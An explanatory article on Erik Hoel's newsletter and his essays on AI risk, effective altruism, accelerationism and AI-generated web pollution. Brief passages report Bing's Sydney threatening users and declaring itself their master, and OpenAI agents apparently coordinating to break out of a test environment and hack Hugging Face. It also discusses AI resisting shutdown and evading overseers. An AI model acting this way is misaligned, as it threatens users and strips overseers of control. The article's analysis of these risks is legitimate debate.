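# The Intrinsic Perspective: Erik Hoel's Substack on AI risk and AI culture

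## What is The Intrinsic Perspective, and why did it call for a ban on AI research?

*The Intrinsic Perspective* is a Substack newsletter by Erik Hoel, an American neuroscientist who studies consciousness and also writes fiction. It began in 2021 and covers several subjects, including AI, education, literature and the state of neuroscience.

Hoel did a doctorate on the neuroscience of consciousness and later worked at Tufts University. Hoel's novel *The Revelations* (2021) is a murder mystery set among consciousness researchers, and *The World Behind the World* (2023) is a non-fiction book about the science of consciousness. By the end of 2022, Hoel had decided to leave Tufts and write on Substack full time. Gilliam, who runs the newsletter FreakTakes, announced the move to its readers.

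Much of the early attention came from Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, which has a large following among people who worry about AI. Scene Wiki's *Erik Hoel*, an index to that blog, lists fifteen issues that mention Hoel between November 2021 and June 2025. In the earliest, Alexander recommends the newsletter as one of the few new ones he was excited about. Hoel won the blog's annual contest in 2022 with a book review. Hoel's AI essays attract a similar group of commenters, including people who work in technology, other novelists, and the founder of a group that campaigns on AI risk.

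The main essays on AI, with two on ethics that stand behind them, are these:

- 30 June 2021: *We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI*, the first call for a ban
- August 2022: *Why I am not an effective altruist* and its follow-up, *We owe the future, but why?*
- February 2023: *I am Bing, and I am evil*, on Microsoft's chatbot and the danger of extinction
- Early 2024: an essay on "AI pollution", the bulk publication of poor machine-made material
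- 2025: *Welcome to the Semantic Apocalypse*, on the loss of meaning in art and language once imitations become unlimited
- 2026: a renewed call for a ban

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future. In 2021 Hoel wrote about "strong" AI, meaning AI with general, human-like ability, as opposed to "weak" AI built for one kind of task. From 2023 the usual term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do most intellectual tasks a person can.

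### A commandment instead of a calculation

The title of the 2021 essay comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965). Long before the story begins, humanity destroyed its thinking machines in a revolt called the Butlerian Jihad. Plough's *maniacal visions* quotes a religious commandment that survives from the revolt: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." The name alludes to the Victorian satirist Samuel Butler. His 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper demanded "war to the death" against machines, as Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* recounts, and he returned to the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Hoel uses "Butlerian Jihad" to mean a movement to stop advanced AI, and he rules out violence.

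Accounts differ on what Herbert's rebels were fighting. Plough describes machines that tried to replace humanity. According to Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI*, people had come to rely on computers so heavily that the technicians who controlled them ruled everyone else. One of Hoel's readers argued that Herbert's humans adopt their rule only after a long war has taught them the danger, and that real societies will probably wait as well. Butler's novel suits Hoel better as a precedent because, in his summary, its civilisation stops work on the threatening technologies in advance.

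Hoel's proposed ban covered only strong AI. In the essay, he wrote that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was not strong AI but was possibly close to it. In the comments on The Intrinsic Perspective, he conceded that there is "no stopping weak AI".

Hoel based his case for a ban on morality because he thought the argument that strong AI is dangerous was too evenly balanced to support one. He wrote that there is "just as much an argument" that AI leads to great hospitals, automated farms and endless leisure as that it leads to robots hunting people down. Anyone who decides by weighing consequences can answer a forecast of disaster with a forecast of paradise, and nobody has the data to settle which is likelier. A moral prohibition doesn't depend on settling that question. One reader, who had never imagined taking a moral stance instead of making a utilitarian argument, thought it was more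 the kind of thing that society might get behind.

Hoel objected partly to the process of building a working artificial mind, because developers would first make a string of failed ones, which he called monsters. But he considered it "far more important than the process" that strong AI is "immoral in and of itself". He thought it would be an abomination, a mind that did not evolve, and that its owners could do little with it except keep it as a slave. The essay's subtitle calls it "a proposal to ban AI research by treating it like human-animal hybrids". People who object to breeding a half-human ape usually start by objecting to making the creature at all, rather than by estimating the odds that it will escape. Their objection would stand even if every hybrid turned out healthy and useful.

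The essay's charge of "abomination" is open to several objections. One commenter saw no wrong in robotic slaves, since "they are machines, not humans". Another pointed out that evolution is a process without morals, so having evolved hardly makes a thing good. The complaint about slavery also requires a machine that can be wronged, and Hoel admitted in the essay that science has no theory of consciousness with which to identify one. He replied in the comments that intelligence without consciousness raises moral problems of its own, and that a conscious AI would be very unlikely to have the mind of "a warm fuzzy mammal capable of love". The second point may well be right, but it concerns how such a mind would behave towards people, so it returns to the argument from danger that he had tried to do without in the essay.

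Hoel wanted to put the burden of proof on developers. A company building an AI would have to show that the system cannot do certain things, fails certain general tests, is specialised in some fundamental way, and is "absolutely not conscious in the way humans are".

### Could a ban work?

The most careful published reply to that last proposal is *A Proposal to ban AI research as “A Sound of Thunder”* (2021), by the science-fiction writer Jetse de Vries. De Vries agrees that people should not create abominations. But the only way to find out whether a system passes a forbidden test is to build it and run the test. If it passes, the company must either destroy it or keep it. If the system is conscious, destroying it looks like killing, and the abomination already exists. Testing a finished system can keep it off the market, which is what most product regulation aims to do. But Hoel objected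 to making such a system at all, and testing it afterward can't prevent that.

Hoel's law might also clash with the demand that AI explain its decisions. De Vries cites the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai, who in 2017 proposed giving AI systems metacognition, an ability to report on their own internal states, so that people could ask a system why it had reached a decision. De Vries describes metacognition as one of the main functions of consciousness, so a law requiring AI to explain itself might push developers towards building conscious AI, which Hoel's law would forbid.

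De Vries then argues that, since nobody can predict which systems will become conscious, the only sure ban is a ban on all AI research, and that people would die as a result. Road accidents killed about 1.35 million people in 2016. If self-driving cars prevented a tenth of those deaths, they would save 135,000 people a year. Hoel can reply that a driving system is weak AI by definition, so the proposal wouldn't ban it. This reply works only if research on weak AI can be separated from research on strong AI. Another commenter doubted that it can, arguing that work on self-driving cars and language models improves the parts that someone will eventually assemble into strong AI.

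De Vries also counts the good lives that future AIs would miss out on if nobody made them. Hoel responded to a similar idea in the comments by asking what people would owe to "a synthetic hive-mind that cares nothing for its members". Artificial minds might be closer to insects than to mammals, and Hoel was not sure that sentience is good in itself.

Another objection is that some states would refuse to sign a ban. De Vries names North Korea, Iran and Russia, and would rather have more enlightened countries build strong AI first. Hoel offered two precedents to a reader with similar doubts. Hoel wrote that the ban on biological weapons has worked, since no major state runs a programme though any easily could, and that nuclear disarmament has cut the number of warheads from 30,000 at the height of the Cold War to about 1,700 viable ones.

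Hoel's warhead figures fit the United States, not the world. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 in the 1960s, and when Hoel wrote, the country had roughly 1,700 warheads deployed and some 2,000 more in reserve. The worldwide total peaked near 70,000 in the mid-1980s, and about 12,000 remain. The reduction is large, but what remains is about seven times what Hoel's number suggests. The other precedent, the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, is weaker. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret programme for most of the next two decades. As a precedent for a ban on AI research, that case rather supports de Vries.

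Hoel's better answer drew on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. Hoel took them to mean that only the largest technology companies could afford to train the systems that matter, and a government can regulate a handful of large companies much as it regulates other industries. The founder of the AI-risk group agreed in principle but thought regulation would be very hard in practice, because rules on research or software are easy to get around and rules on hardware are difficult to design. Hoel did not claim to have the details but promised a piece on regulation. The immediate aim was to move AI safety toward the kind of attention that climate change and nuclear weapons receive.

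### The quarrel with effective altruism

Hoel's distrust of adding up consequences, which was one step in his 2021 argument about AI, became the whole subject of *Why I am not an effective altruist* in August 2022. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good through evidence and calculation, and it is a major funder of work on AI safety. Hoel entered the essay for a $20,000 prize that a funder within the movement had offered for the best criticism of effective altruism. He mentions in the essay that an effective altruist organisation had once given him money.

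Hoel criticizes utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, and calls its flaw a poison. Most people would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, but hardly anyone approves of a surgeon who murders a healthy stranger and uses the organs to save five patients, although both acts sacrifice one person to save five. Hoel compares utilitarianism to Newtonian physics, which works for cannonballs but fails for galaxies.

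These problems are not limited to unusual cases. If a dollar does more good in Bengal than at the local opera, a consistent utilitarian moves it there, then moves the next one, and has no reason to stop. Hoel likens this to arbitrage, in which traders buy where something is cheap and sell where it is expensive until the prices meet. The process ends in what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion people whose lives are worth 100 units each have a total of one trillion units. Two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at one unit each, have a total of two trillion, so a consistent utilitarian prefers the second world.

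Hoel thinks the theory wrongly treats all goods and evils as one currency. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that there must be some number of hiccups that is worse than one person being torn apart by sharks. "No. There isn't," Hoel answers, because goods and evils are not "well-ordered," meaning some pairs have no ranking. The mathematics here is a little off. In the follow-up essay, Hoel says that a holocaust is worse than a stubbed toe, yet no number of stubbed toes adds up to a holocaust. A complete ranking can capture that view if it works like a dictionary, where every word starting with "a" comes before every word starting with "b", regardless of length. Such a ranking compares grave evils first and uses trivial ones only to break ties.

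Such a ranking is consistent, but it has implausible implications when risk is involved. Driving to the pharmacy for a hiccup remedy carries a tiny risk of killing a child. If no number of hiccups can outweigh a child's death, and a small chance of a death counts as a small fraction of one, then nobody is ever permitted to make the trip. Neither essay addresses this problem, which is the main reason many philosophers who dislike the shark example still add harms together.

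Hoel argues that effective altruists must either accept utilitarianism's objectionable conclusions or add rules to avoid them, much as ancient astronomers kept adding circles to save a bad model of the planets. He recommends adding rules until essentially no utilitarianism is left. He also says that the movement does a lot of good and is right about AI safety. Some effective altruists were baffled that he told them to carry on after initially rejecting their movement.

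The essay reached readers well beyond the newsletter. Current Affairs' *Defective Altruism* (2022) said that it "completely devastates" the movement's philosophical foundations, and EconTalk's *Erik Hoel on Effective Altruism, Utilitarianism, and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2022) discussed it for a full episode. "Devastates" is too strong. One reply on the movement's online forum, which Hoel took up in the follow-up, was that murderous surgeons at large would terrify billions of people, so a utilitarian who counted all the consequences would oppose them. Hoel answered that this makes the murder wrong only if people find out. The more common reply was that every moral theory leads to horrible conclusions if taken far enough. For example, a person who may never lie must tell a murderer where a friend is hiding. Hoel grants that this may be so, but argues that theories of rights or duties reach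 such conclusions less often because they do not tell anyone to maximise.

Scott Alexander's response to critics of this general kind was more impatient. Astral Codex Ten's *Effective Altruism As A Tower Of Assumptions* compares the movement to a building, with speculative causes such as AI catastrophe on the upper floors and, at the bottom, the idea that people should set aside some resources to help others and use them well. Rejecting the speculative causes leaves the rest standing. Alexander asks critics who raise exotic cases against utilitarianism whether they give ten per cent of their income to poor people who are not in those cases. This is an effective defence of charity, and Hoel disputes little of it, but it does less to defend the speculative causes, including work on AI.

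### A bet with everyone's life in it

The follow-up essay connects the philosophy to AI. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, wrote that an AI takeover differs morally from other extinctions because the AI agents would carry civilisation on, and that it is "an open question how good or bad such a civilization would be". Hoel was appalled that the passage gave only one reason to fear a takeover, that bad values might become permanent. MacAskill has said that he is not a utilitarian, and he does not say in the passage that killing humanity would be acceptable. But Hoel is right that a theory that counts only total well-being has to leave that question open.

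Six months later, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, Hoel pressed the point in a footnote to the Bing essay. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Hoel supposes that Altman thinks the upside is so large that the bet is worth making "on expectation", and compares this to the way Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder and one of effective altruism's largest donors, ran the exchange. Customers lose their savings when Bankman-Fried loses, but if Altman loses, "you and everyone you know dies". This reasoning is Hoel's guess, and Altman's remark contains no calculation, but some people do think this way, and the reasoning is easy to write down.

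The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Let humanity's future without AGI be worth 1. Suppose that building AGI brings a future worth 10 if it goes well, and that there is a 10% chance of extinction, worth 0. Then

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9,

which beats 1 easily. More generally, if a good outcome is worth *V*, the bet pays whenever the chance of extinction is below 1 − 1/*V*. With *V* = 10 that means any risk under 90%, and with *V* = 1,000 any risk under 99.9%. The rosier the promise, the more danger it excuses. And if a surviving AI civilisation counts for something, say 5 in place of 0, the total rises to 9.5 and human extinction barely registers.

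The problem gets worse when the bet is repeated. If someone takes it ten times, with the stakes multiplied by ten after each win, the expected value climbs to about 3.5 billion, while the chance that anyone is still alive falls to 35%. Hoel's 2022 essay quotes a paper on this problem by the head of FTX's charitable foundation. The paper concludes that anyone who ranks gambles must be timid about large gains, reckless at long odds, or inconsistent, and that all three are "deeply unpalatable".

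An effective altruist would answer that the calculation leaves out the option of waiting. If fifty years of safety work cut the risk from 10% to 1%, and the delay shrank the prize from 10 to 9.9, waiting would be worth 0.99 × 9.9, or about 9.8, against 9 for going now. One reader made the same case under the 2021 essay, arguing that the benefits of AI will still be there in a hundred or a thousand years, so a pause gives up almost nothing. Many in the movement would add that nobody may stake other people's lives without asking them, whatever the total comes to. Once waiting is included, the calculation supports Hoel's ban, but only while waiting is possible. A company that believes a rival will build AGI next year at the same risk can rule out waiting, which leaves it with the 9 for going now. Hoel's ban would still forbid that company to go ahead.

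## Why does Hoel think AI threatens human survival, and how do accelerationists answer?

In 2021 Hoel set aside the argument that AI is dangerous as too evenly balanced, but by February 2023 he was making it outright in *I am Bing, and I am evil*, an essay on The Intrinsic Perspective. Microsoft had just opened a new version of its Bing search engine to testers. Its chatbot, code-named Sydney internally, ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Testers soon posted conversations in which the chatbot insulted and threatened them.

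### What Sydney showed

Most of Hoel's evidence consists of screenshots. One user asked Sydney whether it would permanently incapacitate an enemy if that were the only way to stop them from using prompt injection, the trick of writing a message that gets a chatbot to ignore its instructions. Sydney replied that it did not want to answer. In another conversation it insisted, "You have to obey me, because I am your master." When asked for a short story on any subject, it wrote one in which Sydney goes rogue and disappears.

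Hoel did not think Sydney was a global threat, because it lacked "coherence and intelligence". He admitted in a footnote that he could not verify the screenshots and that one or two might be hoaxes. But the general pattern was real. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, published the transcript of a long conversation in which Sydney told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

Hoel's conclusion was mainly about Microsoft, which had connected a system to the internet without knowing how it would behave. He compared Sydney to Loab, a ghastly woman's face that an artist had found in an image generator the year before. Pictures made from the face became increasingly horrific, and nobody had noticed that part of the model until the public had access to it. A more capable system might have a similar region, and the wrong prompt might trigger it when the system could do real harm.

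The record mostly supports Hoel on this point. In November 2022, during an earlier test, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot was rude and misbehaving. After the February launch, Microsoft curbed Sydney's behaviour within days by limiting conversations to five exchanges, but this didn't remove the cause.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drew a narrower lesson that same month in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* His best guess was that Sydney was acting out a kind of story from its training text and had not developed goals of its own. Microsoft might have used less of the training that makes chatbots polite, which would be easy to fix. But he found it disturbing that nobody could say for certain, since companies were racing to build ever larger "digital brains" with little idea of what went on inside them.

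Several of Hoel's readers also suspected play-acting. One pointed out that much of what people have written about AI involves machines going mad, so a program that predicts text and has been told it is an AI will sometimes produce a mad one. Another thought that Microsoft and OpenAI might have tuned the responses deliberately to attract attention. If Sydney was playing a part, its threats are little evidence of its goals, but they still show that its makers could not predict which part it would play. Hoel asked whether it matters if such a system is only a "stochastic parrot", a program that strings likely words together. It matters a good deal for a chatbot that can only talk, but less for a system that can act, because a program that plays a criminal while connected to real computers can commit real crimes.

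Hoel then imagined that a later version, "Sydney 5.0", had escaped and could copy itself a million times, which makes every single AI "an army waiting to happen". Events in 2026 came closer to this than anything Sydney did. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) recounts podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's analysis of how a group of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, coordinated to break out of their test environment and hack the website Hugging Face. The agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages in the process. The incident did not come close to threatening human survival, but it is much better evidence than Sydney's threats that a company can lose control of its own system.

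### Bombs, climate and extinct relatives

Hoel calls AI the third danger to face humanity as a species, after nuclear weapons and climate change. He chose the comparison partly because it is encouraging. Only two nuclear bombs have been used in war, and countries have worked together to reduce expected warming. He would grade both efforts "solid Ds", which is still a pass. If anything, he was too gloomy about the climate. He gave the United Nations' forecast as 3 to 5°C of warming by 2100, but its environment programme had estimated 2.8°C under existing policies a few months earlier.

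Hoel was "not 100% confident" in the usual thought experiments about AI, including the one in which a machine rewrites its own code to become smarter and so gets better at rewriting it. He noted that early worries about older dangers also involved feedback. Some people had feared that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere, or that melting permafrost would make Earth like Venus. These worst cases remained debatable or proved wrong, but Hoel wrote that "in the end the specifics didn't matter" because the dangers were real anyway.

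The best criticism of the essay is one reader's reply that the specifics mattered enormously. People had the chance to contain nuclear weapons only because the atmosphere did not catch fire. Likewise, muddling through with AI is possible only if the first dangerous system does not improve itself beyond anyone's control. Manhattan Project physicists could at least calculate beforehand that the atmosphere would not ignite, but nobody has a comparable calculation for a machine that improves itself.

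Hoel's other argument comes from prehistory. By his count, about nine human species existed 300,000 years ago, and only one is left. "We almost certainly killed them," he writes, and he thinks a small advantage in intelligence or culture was enough. The evidence doesn't support that much certainty. Researchers also attribute the Neanderthals' extinction to small populations, inbreeding and changes in climate, and most people alive today carry some Neanderthal DNA. The last known *Homo erectus*, on Java, seem to have died more than 100,000 years ago, probably before modern humans arrived there. Hoel allows that there may have been no war and that our ancestors may simply have hunted better, which would support his argument equally well.

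The comparison is also weaker because Neanderthals did not design *Homo sapiens*, whereas developers choose what to train an AI to do. Hoel would answer that Sydney's developers plainly did not get what they chose. In an April 2023 interview on EconTalk, he used animals to explain why good intentions might not help. People may be fond of nearby wildlife and still build a car park over its habitat, and the animals will never understand why.

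Hoel concluded from these arguments that "corporations don't get to decide if we have competitors as a species." He thinks the public and governments should decide, after long debate. This rule doesn't depend on a forecast, so someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1% can accept it as easily as someone who puts it at 50%.

### Is AI more like a battleship or an alarm clock?

Hoel still thought, as he had in 2021, that governments could contain AI because so few companies could build it. The successful models he listed came from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. Training one cost millions of dollars, and so did hiring the experts. He pointed out that administrative spending at DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, had risen in 2021 from £780 million to £1,254 million. He cited George Orwell, who wrote in 1945 that the atom bomb would have plunged the world into barbarism if it were as cheap as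 an alarm clock, but that it was as hard to make as a battleship. Hoel expected advanced AI to remain that hard to build and probably to become more expensive, partly because of regulation.

He was right about the cost of the most advanced models. Sam Altman said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 each year. At that rate, the largest runs would go from $100 million to about $1.4 billion in three years.

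But a trained model is a file, so copying it is much easier than building another battleship. One reader commented under the essay that nearly all the expense is in training, and that a copy can then run on ordinary servers. Hoel relies on this when he imagines a million copied Sydneys, but he did not apply it to his plan for containment, where it means that a thief could copy a model cheaply too.

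The problem appeared within weeks, when someone posted the files for Meta's language model LLaMA online for anyone to download. Meta had released the model to approved researchers about a week earlier, on 24 February 2023. Other companies then began deliberately publishing their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The Chinese company DeepSeek did so in January 2025 with R1, which competed with the best American reasoning models. DeepSeek said the final training run of R1's base model cost about $5.6 million, excluding salaries, earlier experiments and chip purchases. By late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average.

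Companies can therefore keep a given level of ability to themselves only briefly. Governments can still try to control the frontier, because advancing it takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which very few companies make. In 2023, a former federal regulator made a similar suggestion to Hoel, that the computing clusters used for training were the natural place for checks. But the few companies near the frontier now include Chinese ones, so a purely American rule would stop the leaders and leave their closest followers free to overtake them. The nuclear comparison holds in this respect, because containment would take an agreement between rival powers.

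### Panic before a plan

Hoel was impatient with people who treated AI safety as a technical problem. He thought perfectly aligning an AI with human values was like finding a way to phrase wishes so that a genie always grants what the wisher meant. He was also unimpressed by the safety movement's habit of politely asking companies to be careful, which he compared to asking Exxon to stop drilling for oil.

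Hoel recommended panic, lobbying and outrage. He argued that someone in 1970 who understood climate change could have listed many reasons why countries would never cooperate, and that activism would still have been the right response. "Right now, you don't need a plan," he wrote. "You just need to panic." He had hated seeing climate activists throw soup at a glass-covered van Gogh painting, but he came to think that such displays sustain the political will that climate targets depend on. He suggested throwing soup at OpenAI's doors and signed a petition to unplug Bing.

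The former regulator agreed that when something may grow exponentially, the right moment to panic always looks too early, but wanted people to direct that panic toward specific controls. One example was separation of duties, the rule in finance that no one person can both make and approve a decision. Another reader wanted governments to require interpretability, meaning systems whose workings people can inspect. A third was tired of activism and thought the problem too serious for "society's tantrum-throwers".

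The example of 1970 is less encouraging than Hoel makes it sound. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have more than doubled since then. Climate activism may have slowed the growth of emissions, but it took half a century, and warming is slow enough to allow that. Hoel describes AI progress as moving at "breakneck" speed with "no brakes at all", which suggests that activists would have far less time.

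Hoel ruled out violence in a footnote, saying that it "never works in service of a movement". That is too strong, since armed revolts have sometimes won, but the evidence still supports his argument against violence. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun* (McBryde and Syndekit, 2026) recounts how, in April 2026, a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's house and then tried to force his way into OpenAI's headquarters. His username on Discord was "Butlerian Jihadist". He had taken part in the online forums of groups opposed to AI, which condemned the attack, but there is no known link to Hoel.

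### The case for going faster

Accelerationists think people should develop AI as fast as possible. The best-known statement of their case is *Why AI Will Save the World*, which Marc Andreessen published in June 2023. Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. He argues that nearly everything good that people have made came from intelligence, so more intelligence will improve nearly everything, from medicine to art. He predicts that every child will have an endlessly patient AI tutor and every scientist will have an AI assistant.

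Andreessen considers the fear of extinction a category error, because evolution gave living things a drive to survive and compete, and nobody has given one to software. He thinks an AI is no more likely to come alive and turn on its owners than a toaster. He also calls the fear unscientific, because the people who hold it cannot say what observation would prove them wrong.

Hoel also starts from the fact that AI did not evolve, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that people have less reason to trust a mind with no shared ancestry, because it has none of the sympathies that evolution gave to mammals. AI's lack of an evolutionary past isn't enough to establish either conclusion. A machine without a survival instinct could still resist being switched off, since almost any task is easier to finish while running. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment despite having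 no evolutionary past, which counts against Andreessen's description of AI as something people own and control.

His demand for a test is fairer. Nobody can test extinction itself, but people can test the steps that would lead to it, such as whether a system evades its overseers or copies itself without permission. Hoel's essay sets no threshold for such tests and says that plans can come later, which leaves no way to tell when the panic should stop.

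Andreessen also distinguishes "Baptists" from "bootleggers", two groups that supported Prohibition in the United States. The Baptists believed that alcohol was ruining society, while the bootleggers expected to profit from a ban. In AI, the Baptists are people who sincerely worry about the technology, such as Hoel, and the bootleggers are executives who would welcome rules that keep out competitors. The argument applies to Hoel's plan, which relies on AI staying expensive and treats the cost of regulation as an advantage. Andreessen wants start-ups and open-source developers to compete freely with the large companies, so he would regard the outcome Hoel wants as a cartel. But Andreessen invests in AI companies and profits from a lack of rules, so readers can discount his views for the same reason they would discount a bootlegger's.

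Andreessen ends the essay with China, which he regards as the real danger. He argues that if the West slows down, an authoritarian state will set the terms on which everyone uses AI. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, from October 2023, he added that slowing AI will cause deaths and that preventing a life-saving AI is a form of murder. De Vries had reasoned similarly about self-driving cars.

A smaller group, which calls itself effective accelerationism, disagrees with Andreessen about what AI is. According to its founding texts, from 2022, the movement has no particular loyalty to biological life as the carrier of intelligence. People who hold this view can accept Hoel's prediction that machines will replace humans but deny that this is bad. That dispute is about whether humanity's survival matters for its own sake, so evidence about what AI systems do will not settle it.

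These positions address similar questions to Hoel's but are not replies to him. Andreessen's essay does not mention Hoel, and no leading accelerationist seems to have answered him by name. Hoel did write about the subject, notably in a January 2025 post called *Stop speedrunning to a dystopia*, whose title refers to the practice of trying to finish a video game as fast as possible.

### From GPT-5 to a new ban

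Hoel's alarm has risen and fallen with his opinion of the technology. In the Bing essay, he declared that AGI had arrived, "even if it is in an extremely beta form". By March 2025, he was more worried in the near term about damage to culture than about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, Hoel called its debut "slop" in a headline.

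Hoel's tone changed in 2026. In May he published *But Dumbo could already fly?*, about OpenAI's success with problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the subtitle he calls the post "100% pure human copium", internet slang for the comforting stories people tell themselves after a defeat. On 15 September he published *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment*, subtitled "It's time to ban smart machines making smarter machines". On 11 September 2001 the passengers of United Airlines Flight 93 learned by phone that hijackers had flown other planes into buildings, and they rushed the cockpit. Everyone aboard died, but the plane never reached its target. The comparison is much more desperate than the passing grades of 2023. The post drew 117 comments, the second most of any he published between April and mid-November.

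Others shared Hoel's alarm that month. Five days earlier, Thompson had described a "firestorm" after a researcher left Anthropic over fears of AI getting out of control, with dozens of politicians calling for new rules. Much of the worry concerned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI systems. Hoel had declined to rely on this feedback loop in 2023, but his new subtitle proposes to ban it. It also threatens his old plan for containment, because a company whose machines can do the work of AI researchers no longer needs experts who cost millions to hire.

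In 2021, Hoel proposed banning a kind of mind. De Vries objected that a company could find out whether a system was forbidden only by building it. A ban on letting AI run a company's research avoids this problem, because a regulator can impose it without first deciding whether any system is conscious or has human-like ability.

A ban on machines making machines would need to say how much of the work a person must do, since programmers at AI companies already use AI to write code. Lawmakers face a similar problem. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported a week before Hoel's post that bills in the United States and Britain sought to ban superintelligent systems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that Senator Sanders's bill would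 outlaw.

By November Hoel had become more hopeful about engineering. In *Introducing: Qualiaphobic AI* (2026), he writes that AI's abilities keep growing, though "spikily", meaning much faster at some tasks than at others. In 2023 he had dismissed technical work on alignment as "a bunch of math about how to make perfect wishes to genies", but he now thinks the problem of getting AI to do what its users intend can "probably" be solved, or at least greatly improved. He worries more about a whole population of machines with aims of their own, which he compares to a cuckoo hatched in another bird's nest, pushing humanity toward the edge, perhaps an inch at a time. In response, he proposes a technical research programme to build AI that cannot be conscious and so has no claim to humanity's place.

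## How does Hoel think generative AI damages culture, and is he right?

Hoel has made two separate arguments that generative AI damages culture. His pollution argument is that easily produced AI material piles up until people struggle to find anything true or well made. His argument about meaning is that people who see endless imitations stop caring about the originals, even when the imitations are pretty and fool nobody. In 2025 he called this loss of meaning his greatest near-term fear about AI, ahead of superintelligence. The pollution argument has much more evidence.

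### Two hundred workbooks for one sale

Early in 2024 Hoel published *Here lies the internet, murdered by generative AI*. It begins with his own book, *The World Behind the World*, for which someone was selling "workbooks" full of nonsensical summaries on Amazon. Sports Illustrated had run articles under the names of invented writers, and the website Futurism traced the portrait of one, "Drew Ortiz", to a site that sold AI-generated faces. The magazine's publisher blamed a contractor, which said that people had written the articles under pen names. The evidence that the faces were fake is therefore stronger than the evidence that a machine wrote the text.

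Hoel was angriest about videos for toddlers. He found YouTube channels where characters came and went for no reason and singing parrots had four eyes. One how-to video advertised a channel's $1.2 million in earnings. Wired followed up and found signs of generative AI behind some channels with millions of subscribers, Hoel wrote that March in a New York Times essay reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune (2024).

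The workbooks show why people make this material. Hoel says they sell for $9.99 and cost "only a few cents" each to make. If each costs 5 cents, one sale covers the cost of making about 200 workbooks, or about 140 if the shop keeps 30% of the price. A seller who finds one careless buyer for every hundred titles would still make money.

Hoel calls this a tragedy of the commons, a term from a 1968 article by the ecologist Garrett Hardin. Each herdsman on a shared pasture gains the full value of an extra cow but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so everyone adds cows until the pasture fails. Suppose a seller makes $10 from one more workbook, which wastes a cent's worth of time for each of 2,000 shoppers. The total harm is $20, but the seller, as one of those shoppers, bears only one cent of it. A seller who holds back out of conscience doesn't help much, because a less scrupulous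 one can sell a workbook instead.

Hoel blames OpenAI for failing to foresee this. When the company announced its language model GPT-2 in 2019, it warned that malicious actors might use such systems for fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam. Hoel thinks it should have worried about "users" as well as "actors", because ordinary people who fill the web with AI-generated text do similar damage without meaning to. This is a little harsh, since spam was on OpenAI's list and the workbooks are a kind of spam. AI made scam books much cheaper to produce, but they had already been a problem on Amazon for years, as Mary Rasenberger, the head of the Authors Guild, said in Michigan Public's *Authors push back on the growing number of AI 'scam' books* (2024).

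### How much of it is there?

In May 2024, on the WBUR radio programme *How AI is polluting our culture*, Hoel guessed that AI might be producing 5% of online content. That guess holds up well. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million webpages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for AI detectors' errors. Their growth rates imply roughly 8% for May 2024. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, and the share was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 before 2025.

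Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI in only 10% of a sample of English pages from July 2026. They used one of the same detectors but did not correct for its errors, which may explain part of the gap. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third. That figure may not represent all newer pages, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date and, as Pew Research Center notes in its methodology, those pages are not a random subset of the web.

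About four-fifths of the growth comes from sites that few well-connected sites link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by the number and importance of the sites linking to them. The lowest-ranked sites, mainly run by small businesses, local groups and individuals, had AI text on 27.5% of their pages, compared with 11.6% for the highest-ranked. Both studies also count human writing that AI has edited, so a roofer's page tidied up by a chatbot counts the same as spam. "Murdered" is therefore too strong, though even on the highest-ranked sites more than one page in ten now contains AI text.

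There is less evidence on video. In 2025 the video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and classed 104 of the first 500 short videos it was shown as AI-generated. One account is a tiny sample, but the result suggests that viewers can encounter AI-generated videos without looking for them.

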